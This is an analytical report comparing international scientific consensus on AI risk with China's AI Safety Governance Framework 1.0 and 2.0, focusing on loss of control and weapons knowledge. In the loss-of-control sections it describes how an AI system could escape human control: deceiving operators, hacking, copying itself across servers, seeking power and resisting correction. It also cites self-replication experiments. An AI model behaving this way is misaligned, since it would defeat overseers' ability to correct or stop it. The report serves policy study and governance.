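# International scientific consensus on AI risk and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

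## The documents compared and how a trace is recognised

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes most of China's technical standards on AI safety and security, published Framework 1.0 in September 2024, Framework 2.0 in September 2025 and Framework 3.0 in September 2026. Two notable dangers they cover are that people might lose control of an advanced AI system and that AI might give terrorists the knowledge to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. China's binding rules on AI mainly govern what AI services may show the public. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy only recently, and through non-binding documents.

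By the time Framework 2.0 came out, scientists from China, North America and Europe had spent two years writing joint texts about the same dangers. The term "consensus documents" here covers four series of these texts: the Bletchley Declaration, the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Four concepts recur in them. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The second concept is the spread of weapons knowledge, above all through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Capability evaluation means testing what a model can do, including dangerous things. Post-deployment monitoring means watching a released model for failures, misuse and incidents.

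All four concepts have some counterpart in the Chinese framework. It is harder to tell how much of the scientists' agreement became an obligation for anyone in China, and whether the shared concepts came from the scientists. Both answers depend on what kind of text each document is.

### The international documents

Only the IDAIS statements among the four recommend policy in any detail. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley in October 2023. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, often written Ya-Qin Zhang in English, is a former president of the search company Baidu. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai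 in 2025 and London in 2026.

At its first meeting, in Oxford, IDAIS (2023) called for mandatory registration and third-party audits of advanced models, and for procedures to shut down an unsafe one immediately. In Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines", behaviours and capabilities that no AI system should have. In Venice that September, they turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and would let countries make market access depend on compliance. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, took part in Venice alongside Yao. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Xue as a key adviser to China's State Council.

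At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. China was among them, represented by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade quotes the declaration's phrase about a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and reports a commitment to cooperate and share information. The declaration contains no evidence review and hardly any safeguards, but it is the only one of the consensus documents that the Chinese state itself endorsed.

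The summit also gave rise to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of evidence chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025 (UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report*). Two shorter updates followed, the second on 25 November 2025 (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025). The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and is narrower than the first. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright.

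The UK government's July 2025 list names Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as China's nominee to the report's international advisory panel. Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, belongs to its writing group. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers make no specific policy recommendations, but they describe safeguards that others already use. For example, twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A regulator can learn of a practice from the report, but the report does not advise making it compulsory.

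The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets priorities for technical research and explicitly excludes research on AI policy. It began as a draft by an eight-member planning committee, which included Xue Lan and Zhang. The committee drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and on research agendas from companies, institutes and academics. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft on 26 April 2025, and the committee revised it over several rounds. Yi Zeng contributed, as did researchers from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all in an individual capacity.

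*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the second edition, followed in July 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) again call it "not a policy document", but it is closer to policy than the first edition. A new note sorts the research by policy area, and a companion report sets out ten principles, including interruptibility and human oversight, for managing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Chinese participation also grew. Five of the fourteen steering committee members come from Chinese institutions: Xue, Yao, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

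These differences limit what a Chinese regulator could have taken from each document. A report that recommends nothing can be a source for a concept, a definition or a finding, but not for a rule. For example, one governance measure in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), or Framework 1.0, is a rule to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold. Among the consensus documents of the time, only the IDAIS statements contained a similar rule. But China had kept its own registry of recommendation algorithms since 2022, so the similarity alone does not show where TC260 found the idea.

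The documents are not independent of one another. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang appear in three of the four series, and the Singapore text openly builds on the *International AI Safety Report*. A concept that appears in all of them is therefore weaker evidence of agreement among scientists than it would be if four separate groups had reached it. A Chinese professor's name on a statement also does not make it Chinese government policy, even if the professor advises the government.

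Dates also limit which documents could have influenced each version. TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, one day after the Venice meeting closed. Framework 1.0 could therefore have drawn on the Oxford and Beijing statements, the Bletchley Declaration and the interim report, but hardly on the Venice statement. Framework 2.0 could also have drawn on the full report of January 2025, the first Singapore Consensus, and the Venice and Shanghai statements. The 2026 editions came too late for 2.0 and could have influenced only 3.0. By then the framework could also have influenced the international documents, since Bengio and colleagues cite Framework 2.0 in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

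### The Chinese bodies and the framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and it guides the work on the framework. TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration of China. Some translations still use its older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, which readers can mistake for a separate body. The third participant is CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, which usually handles cyberattacks and other network incidents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places both TC260 and CNCERT/CC under CAC.

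According to CAC's notice of 15 September 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT/CC organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft Framework 2.0 under CAC's guidance, as a "technical document" of TC260. In Geopolitechs' view, the regulator has stopped rushing out new binding rules on AI and keeps its influence by updating the framework yearly. This is commentary, but the yearly timing is consistent with it.

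The first two editions appeared during CAC's annual cybersecurity week, 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and 2.0 on 15 September 2025, the latter in Kunming. Each came with an official English translation. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the series is aimed at a domestic audience rather than at foreign diplomats, although the stated purpose of 1.0 is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. China released 2.0 at a domestic event and not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where it presented a different initiative, and Framework 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. If they are right, a shared concept deserves more weight, because borrowed vocabulary is more likely to have consequences in a text for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers than in one for foreign diplomats.

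Framework 1.0 runs to 27 pages in English. It sets out principles, classifies 26 risks, and then covers technical measures against them, broader governance measures and safety guidelines. A table at the end matches risks with measures. Sources disagree on how many classes of risk 1.0 contains. Geopolitechs lists three: risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and "derivative" risks (indirect effects on society and the environment). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from the office of the European standardization expert in China, lists only the first two and describes derivative risks as new in 2.0.

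SESEC is right. TC260's own English text of 1.0 has two classes, with thirteen risks in each, and the closing table has the same two. The confusion is understandable, because 1.0 does list disruption of employment and "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", but among the ethical risks, a subgroup of application risks. Two other examples that Geopolitechs gives for the supposed third class, the electricity consumption of data centres and students' loss of creativity, do not appear in 1.0. Geopolitechs probably described 1.0 using the classes of 2.0. This mistake would hide a change made between 2024 and 2025, when the drafters gave the wider effects of AI a class of their own.

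Framework 2.0 keeps the general order of 1.0 and adds to it. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the principles now include one on preventing loss of control. The risk section has the three classes of risk (inherent, application and derivative) and a scheme for grading risks by severity. Technical measures follow, each aimed at particular risks. The governance measures are tasks for the state and for industry at large, such as legislation, ethical review and a system for assessing AI safety. Framework 2.0 also adds an appendix on "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI".

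The safety guidelines changed most in their arrangement. In 1.0, TC260 grouped them by reader, with separate lists for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. The guidelines in 2.0 contain more than thirty measures, arranged by stage of a system's life, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. Geopolitechs overstates the contrast between the versions when it calls 1.0 a declaration and 2.0 an instruction manual. One of its examples of the new practicality is the ability to roll a system back to an earlier version, which TC260 had already asked developers for in 1.0.

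### The order of legal force

Chinese authorities can state a requirement in several kinds of document, and the consequences of ignoring it differ greatly from one kind to another. The table lists these kinds from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Issued by | Legal force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document | TC260 | None | Framework 2.0 |
| Practice guideline | TC260 | None; practical advice | Guidelines on AI emergency response, September 2025 |
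| Recommended national standard | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Voluntary, unless a law, rule or contract refers to it | Safety specifications for generative AI training data |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or SAMR and SAC on its authority | Compulsory | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Ministry rule | CAC and other ministries | Compulsory, with limited penalties | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
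| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Compulsory; prevails over all the others | Cybersecurity Law |

Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank above ministry rules and below laws. Framework 2.0 belongs in the first row. The lawyer Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, similarly described version 1.0 as "non-binding yet helpful guidance".

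A document's rank does not fully determine how much it binds companies. Some texts without legal force are quasi-binding because regulators apply them in practice, for example as criteria for an approval. A company that needs the approval to launch a product has little choice but to meet them. A concept can also reach the highest rank in the table without requiring anything of the companies that build AI systems. The legislature added a passage on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the passage as a policy signal that places no new binding obligation on AI developers.

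Content also moves from one kind of document to another. A national standard usually begins as a draft that TC260 publishes for comment, as happened in April 2024 with SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). The framework is meant to supply content for such standards, and four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary, and expect the Chinese system to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. If they are right, the guidance in 2.0 may not stay non-binding for long. This is a forecast, so each concept still has to be checked separately.

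### The four-step test

A word that occurs in both a consensus document and a Chinese text shows very little. Four questions, the same for every concept, separate a shared word from a shared obligation:

1. Is the term present in the Chinese text, in English or in an established Chinese equivalent such as *shikong* (失控) for loss of control?
2. Do both sides mean the same thing by it?
3. Do they propose the same kind of safeguard?
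4. Does anyone have a duty to apply the safeguard, and does an authority enforce that duty?

The second question is needed because translations can mislead. Framework 1.0 uses "loss of control" in a passage on self-driving cars and automated diagnosis to mean a system failing through improper use or an outside attack. A word search would wrongly count this as a match with the scientists' concept. The questions need separate answers because a Chinese standard may require a safeguard without using the scientists' name for the danger. For the fourth question, quasi-binding texts form a middle category between advice and an enforced duty.

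The labelling of AI-generated content is not among the four concepts, but it shows how the test works. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists watermarks and standards for content metadata among the tools against abusive images. In Framework 1.0, TC260 proposed explicit and implicit labels on AI output so that users can judge where it comes from. The term is present and the meaning is close, although the Singapore text focuses on abuse while the Chinese text focuses on credibility. The safeguard is also of the same kind, a mark that people can see or machines can read. Framework 1.0 created no duty, since it only recommended writing standards. By October 2025 labelling standards were in effect, one of them mandatory, so providers now have a duty that regulators can enforce. However, the Chinese proposal is almost two years older than the 2026 Singapore text and cannot have come from it. Even a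 concept that passes all four steps may therefore have reached China by another route or started there.

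## Loss of human control over AI

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer does not meet this definition, nor does a self-driving car that crashes, because its owner can still take it off the road. Scientists disagree about how likely such a loss of control is.

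The report also describes how humans could lose control of an AI system. The system would need abilities that help it get around human control, such as deceiving people, hacking computers, copying itself to other machines or noticing when somebody is testing it. It would also have to use those abilities against its operators, either because somebody built it to do so or because training had given it goals that its developers did not intend. People could also lose control passively, by relying on AI decisions so heavily that they stopped checking them. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible and some consider it likely, while others think the probability is modest but the harm would be severe enough to deserve attention.

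The IDAIS statements are less reserved. In Venice the participants warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Under their Beijing red lines of March 2024, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to unduly increase its own power and influence. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025 the participants added that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The full scenario can still be called hypothetical, because a model can resist correction in an experiment long before any model can permanently escape human control.

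Three of the Chinese scientists behind the consensus documents, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, also helped to write a fuller account of how control might fail. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The paper argues that training data never covers every situation, so a system can pursue undesirable goals in conditions it never met in training. To advance those goals, the system might gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form coalitions with people or other AI systems. It might then copy itself across servers around the world to avoid human intervention, much as computer worms already spread and evade detection. The article is not one of the consensus documents, but it came out less than four months before Framework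 1.0 and describes the danger step by step, so the Chinese text can be compared with it.

### From one sentence to a principle

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers loss of human control in a single sentence, the last of its ethical risks. Framework 2.0 keeps most of that sentence and adds a good deal around it.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
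| Place of the scenario | Ethical risks, within application risks | Derivative risks |
| Trigger | Fast development of AI technologies | A sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence |
| Behaviour of the system | Acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | The same four behaviours |
| Outcome | An attempt to seize control from humans | Competition with humanity for control |
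| Principle on loss of control | None | Trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control |
| Nearest safeguard | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final decision for humans, circuit breakers, one-click control, regular tests by developers |

Version 2.0 lists the same four behaviours as version 1.0, although according to the IDAIS participants, evidence of models undermining control had begun to accumulate in the year between them. Two of the behaviours, self-replication and seeking power, closely match the Beijing red lines. The outcome sounds milder in 2.0, but this may be due to the translation rather than the drafting. Version 2.0 also adds the leap in intelligence, which in Jiang's translation "cannot be excluded".

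The larger change is the principle, in which TC260 commits itself to strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity" and to keeping AI under human control at all times. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a terminology study from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), gives the text in Chinese and English. The sentence in 1.0 did not mention human survival, and the scenario's place at the end of a list made it easy to dismiss as a remote worry. A principle is meant to guide the whole document, so anyone who turns the framework into standards now has a reason to consider loss of control even when writing about more ordinary subjects.

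### A trigger and an outcome, but no cause

TC260 describes what triggers the process, what the system then does and how it ends, but not why a more intelligent system would seek resources or power. The *Science* article explains this by a goal that the system acquired in training and that its developers did not intend. In the Chinese passage, self-awareness seems to take the place of such an explanation. The passage's heading in 2.0 refers to an awakening of "self-awareness" and an escape from human control.

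The Chinese passage differs in meaning from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition and the Beijing red lines, neither of which mentions consciousness. A system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. A developer who took the Chinese passage literally would look for signs of consciousness, for which there is no accepted test, while one who followed the scientists would check whether the model deceives its testers or copies itself without permission. However, the heading puts the Chinese word for self-awareness in quotation marks, so the word may be meant loosely, perhaps for a model's knowledge of its own situation. That reading would be closer to the view of the scientists, who count such knowledge among the dangerous abilities.

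In both versions, the scenario omits deception and resistance to being corrected or shut down, which would make a loss of control hard to notice and hard to reverse. Someone who had read only the framework would picture an open struggle for power, but the scientists worry at least as much about a system that appears to cooperate.

Framework 2.0 probably reflects a fuller understanding of the causes than its scenario describes. The new principle lists value alignment, or shaping a system so that its goals agree with human values, among the means of keeping AI trustworthy. This only makes sense as a safeguard if wrong goals are part of the problem. The scenario does not mention goals, so readers have to make that connection themselves.

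Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have studied one of the four behaviours, self-replication, in much finer detail. Their paper, published between June and September 2025 and described by Concordia AI, splits it into four stages: an AI agent recognises that its situation calls for intervention, forms an intention to replicate, makes the copy and then verifies that copying achieved its purpose. The researchers placed agents in two situations that might prompt this, a spike in system load and a cut in the agent's own operating resources. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". These were staged experiments, and a copy made in a test environment is far from an irreversible escape. Still, a standard could use stages like these to specify what a tester should look for, which the framework does not do when it lists only "self-replication".

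### The final decision and the off switch

Framework 2.0 covers safeguards more fully than causes. According to Sheehan and Singer, loss of control tops the list in the framework's new appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control. A circuit breaker usually stops a process that passes a preset limit, and one-click control presumably lets an operator intervene with a single command. Geopolitechs also lists kill switches among the framework's technical measures.

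The consensus documents contain the same kind of safeguard, in the shutdown procedures of the Oxford statement and later in the Singapore principle of interruptibility for AI agents. The closest technical measure in Framework 1.0 was a call for efficient emergency management and control in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. Because that measure depends on where an AI system is used, it would not cover a very capable model still inside its developer's laboratory, where many of the scientists' scenarios begin. The appendix in 2.0 refers to the critical stages of AI systems, so it is not tied to particular sectors.

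Against the danger that TC260 describes, a final human decision would work best when the loss of control is passive, meaning that people hand over more and more choices without noticing. Even then, it can become a formality if the person in charge approves whatever the system proposes. Against a system that actively undermines human control, it helps only as long as that person receives honest information, which is why the omission of deception matters.

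An off switch works only on machines that the operator controls. In TC260's own scenario, the system has already acquired outside resources and copied itself, so one-click control over the original would leave the copies running. Circuit breakers are therefore useful early, for instance when an agent begins to exceed its permissions, but much less useful in the extreme situations for which TC260 proposes them. Bengio, Yao and the other IDAIS participants put more weight on measures taken beforehand, such as having developers demonstrate safety, which they called for in Venice.

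Framework 2.0 does include an earlier check, in which developers are to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. In the English half of the Tsinghua glossary, developers "will be required" to conduct these tests. The Chinese half describes regular testing but has no word for a requirement. Neither half names a result that would oblige a developer to stop.

### What "control" covers

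Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on loss of control for Tsinghua CISS's glossary in December 2025. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. Writers usually treat it as the opposite of control, so anything short of control counts as a loss of it. A national standards committee had made preventing loss of control a principle three months before Li wrote the entry.

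Using the scenario in 2.0 as a reference, Li then proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives that people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The second condition is close to the consensus documents, but the first is far broader, since it would include any model that misunderstands an instruction. Li also leaves out the condition that makes the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition so narrow, that there is no clear way to regain control.

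The glossary lists two other uses of *shikong* under the same heading. A white paper on AI agents uses it for an agent that leaves its preset path, with unpredictable physical consequences. Framework 2.0 uses it where TC260 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In that passage, society loses control of dangerous knowledge while the AI system does what its user asks. A search of 2.0 for *shikong* would therefore turn up a different kind of danger. It could also miss the most relevant heading, because the title of the self-awareness scenario instead uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "to break away from human control".

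For greater precision, Li draws on two tests in international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Li suggests applying these tests with an AI system in place of the armed group. The analogy partly fits AI agents, since a company may direct an agent's work in general without ordering each step. But lawyers use these tests to decide who is responsible for an act, not whether anyone could have stopped it, which is the central question in the scientists' concept of loss of control.

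Authors outside China also lack a settled definition of loss of control. In November 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed the definitions used in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It then proposed its own scale, which runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. A similar scale would have helped TC260, which uses one term for everything from a misbehaving agent to a threat to human survival.

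"Controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference. Sheehan and Singer similarly see in Framework 2.0 a fear that AI could escape human control and therefore the party's control.

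The text partly supports this. In the scenario, control clearly means human control over machines, since the AI system's opponent is humanity as a whole. The measures are more mixed. The Tsinghua glossary's measures against loss of control include "safety guardrails", which filter user inputs and model outputs to keep the output controllable and compliant. Such filters can block instructions for a cyberattack, but they can also block political content that the authorities forbid. They would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

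The two meanings of "loss of control" can lead to the same safeguard. A regulator that wants to stop a service from spreading forbidden content needs a way to interrupt it, which could also be used in an accident. China might therefore require a safeguard against loss of control for reasons that have little to do with the scientists' concern. This is another reason to consider the safeguard separately from the meaning of the term.

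China's leaders have since used the term more openly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a Californian institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to refine "measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati considers this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that the speech proves concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it. An essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal seemed to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

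### How urgent Chinese experts think it is

Two Chinese experts treated the new principle as a turning point when Framework 2.0 came out. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, as Jiang reports. Wang thought the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations" and counted this among its most important updates. Hong also stresses the framework's alignment with international norms.

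Both commentaries call for some caution. Wang's appeared on the website of CAC, which had guided the drafting of 2.0. Sheehan and Singer, who quote Hong, consider such explainers informative about how influential scholars read the document but an imperfect guide to future regulation. Hong also overstates what was new, because 1.0 already included both an AI system that tries to seize control and the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. Version 2.0 gave these dangers more prominence and set out a more detailed response. Wang's description of the principle's purpose puts national security and social stability beside the long-term survival of humanity, so even an enthusiastic reader did not take the principle to be about runaway AI alone.

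The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, reached a very different judgement. CAICT helps to set national AI standards and runs safety evaluations. On 24 November 2025, ten weeks after the release of 2.0, it published a report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence as a "medium-low" priority for governance.

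CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they do less harm but are likely and involve mature technology. Loss of control ranks below these leaks because it scores low on likelihood and maturity, despite its very high severity. CAICT still asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance.

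This procedure is reasonable for a body that has to divide limited resources among many risks, but it counts low near-term likelihood and low technological maturity separately, even though the first is largely a result of the second. Counting both lowers the priority of any future danger, however grave. The experts in the *International AI Safety Report* who think the probability is modest start from a similar estimate but reach the opposite conclusion, because they let severity decide. The disagreement is thus more about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss, and how long it takes to prepare, than about the facts.

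In one respect, CAICT is closer than TC260 to the scientists' position. It divides the frontier risks of models into self-awareness and "alignment resistance". The second term, which suggests a model that resists attempts to correct its goals, has no counterpart in the framework's scenario. CAICT's example of self-awareness, a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language, is less convincing, because two programs can exchange a code without being aware of anything.

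Other prominent Chinese experts sounded more alarmed. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that at the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that humans could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. In an interview that Concordia AI summarises, Li Yan, who directs the technology institute of a leading national security think tank, named loss of control over self-learning systems as one of two global dangers. In November an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises, proposed that countries agree on emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. However, the official summaries of that conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concludes that experts there, not yet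 political leaders, were driving the discussion.

Despite the medium-low ranking in November, CAICT soon did some of the preparation it had recommended. A later issue of AI Safety in China reports that on 10 February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark with a category for frontier safety, which includes deception and loss of control. By September 2026, when TC260 published Framework 3.0, China's AI regulator was also drawing attention to loss of control, according to AI Safety in China.

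### The four-step test

Framework 2.0 uses the term *shikong* ("loss of control") in the title of a principle and separately discusses AI that breaks away from human control. Framework 1.0 included this scenario under a similar name but had no corresponding principle.

The scientists and TC260 partly agree on what "loss of control" means. Both describe a system that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power against human wishes, and both link this to the fate of humanity. TC260 adds self-awareness, which the scientists' definition does not require, and leaves deception and resistance to oversight out of its scenario. It also uses the Chinese word for "loss of control" to describe the spread of weapons knowledge.

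The safeguards in Framework 2.0 again partly match those in the consensus documents, though more closely than in 2024. Human authority over final decisions, the means to interrupt a system and regular testing all have counterparts in those documents. But the IDAIS participants want developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within red lines, while Framework 2.0 calls for regular tests without stating which results would require work to stop.

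Framework 2.0 is a technical document and created no duties, so the authorities could not use it to penalise a developer that built no circuit breaker or skipped the tests. Two stronger instruments followed within two months, but neither created such a duty. Concordia AI notes that TC260's practice guideline on AI emergencies, published on 22 September 2025, does not mention loss of control. The passage on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law of 28 October commits the state, not developers, to improving risk monitoring and safety oversight.

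## Weapons knowledge and open-weight models

The other danger that Framework 2.0 calls *shikong* is that a terrorist who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon could use an AI system to get knowledge they could not otherwise find or understand. The scientists and TC260 both take this danger seriously, but to reduce it, the scientists would measure how much help a model gives, while TC260 would keep the knowledge out of the model.

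### Help beyond a search engine

Another red line that the IDAIS participants drew in Beijing concerns AI systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Judging whether a system does this requires comparing what people can do with it and without it. Much of the relevant science is already in textbooks and journals, so a model that repeats it does not necessarily make a weapon easier to design. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, such as a search engine.

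Researchers can use an uplift study to estimate how much a model helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone. They give two groups the same task, let both use the internet but only one use the model, and compare the results. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for part of the weapons work, because it would be irresponsible to have participants make a weapon.

According to the January 2025 report, new models could write better technical plans than experts with doctorates, but it was uncertain how much this would help a novice in practice. A novice would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. According to the 2026 edition, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

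### The weapons passage in Framework 2.0

TC260's Framework 2.0 warns of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The list includes missiles, which are not part of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category, and the framework adds that misuse would undermine existing control regimes. Both details make the passage read more like arms control than AI research.

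Users can get this knowledge from an AI system in two ways. As Jiang reports, TC260 points out that developers train models on broad collections of data, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the web or a separate collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. This lets a chatbot draw on recent news or internal files without being retrained. According to TC260, extremists could use these capabilities to acquire know-how and even to design, make and use the weapons.

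Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training data inevitably includes dual-use knowledge, which has civilian and military uses. As one countermeasure, TC260 asks developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data.

In Framework 1.0, TC260 had already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design and use such weapons, and had called for excluding sensitive data. That 2024 wording was closer to the scientists' view in one respect, because it described a change in what non-experts can do. The 2025 passage better explains where the knowledge comes from, but says less about how much difference the model makes.

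### Filtering what a model learns

Filtering weapons knowledge out of training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model's weights are released. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or screen its inputs and outputs, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the screen. If the model never learned the knowledge, an attacker would have to find it and supply it.

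Its most obvious gap, which is in TC260's own passage, is that even a model that learned nothing about a weapon in training can read a retrieved document about it and explain the difficult parts. Filters on inputs and outputs, which 2.0 also recommends, could catch some of this on a hosted service, but not on a copy that someone runs privately.

It is also hard to decide which data are sensitive, because much of the underlying knowledge is ordinary chemistry and biology. A narrow filter would leave in the basic knowledge that TC260 worries about, while a broad one would make the model less useful for medicine. Even after filtering the data, a developer has to test the model to find out whether it can work out the missing parts from what remains.

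An uplift study catches what a filter misses because it measures how much a model helps people, wherever the knowledge came from. But it doesn't reduce risk by itself. Someone still has to set a capability threshold that defines how much help is too much. The studies are also slow and expensive, and each result applies to one model with one set of tools. If testers compare each new model only with the one before it, small increases can add up to a large one that no single study detects. For an open-weight model, testers would also have to test versions without safeguards and with extra training, since other people will make those versions later.

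CAICT has tested something similar for cyberattacks. Its November 2025 report covers 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai). According to AI Safety in China, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The figures don't measure how much more people obtained than they would have without the models, but CAICT could test this by adding a comparison group.

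Filtering and testing would work better together, because filtering reduces the danger and testing checks whether it has been reduced enough. TC260's choice of filtering is understandable, since an inspector can check a data set against a list, while an uplift study needs volunteers, specialists and secure premises.

### Inherited defects and malicious models

Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which the framework calls "open-source". The framework's preface lists efficient, lightweight open models among the breakthroughs that prompted the new edition, because they had made AI much easier to deploy.

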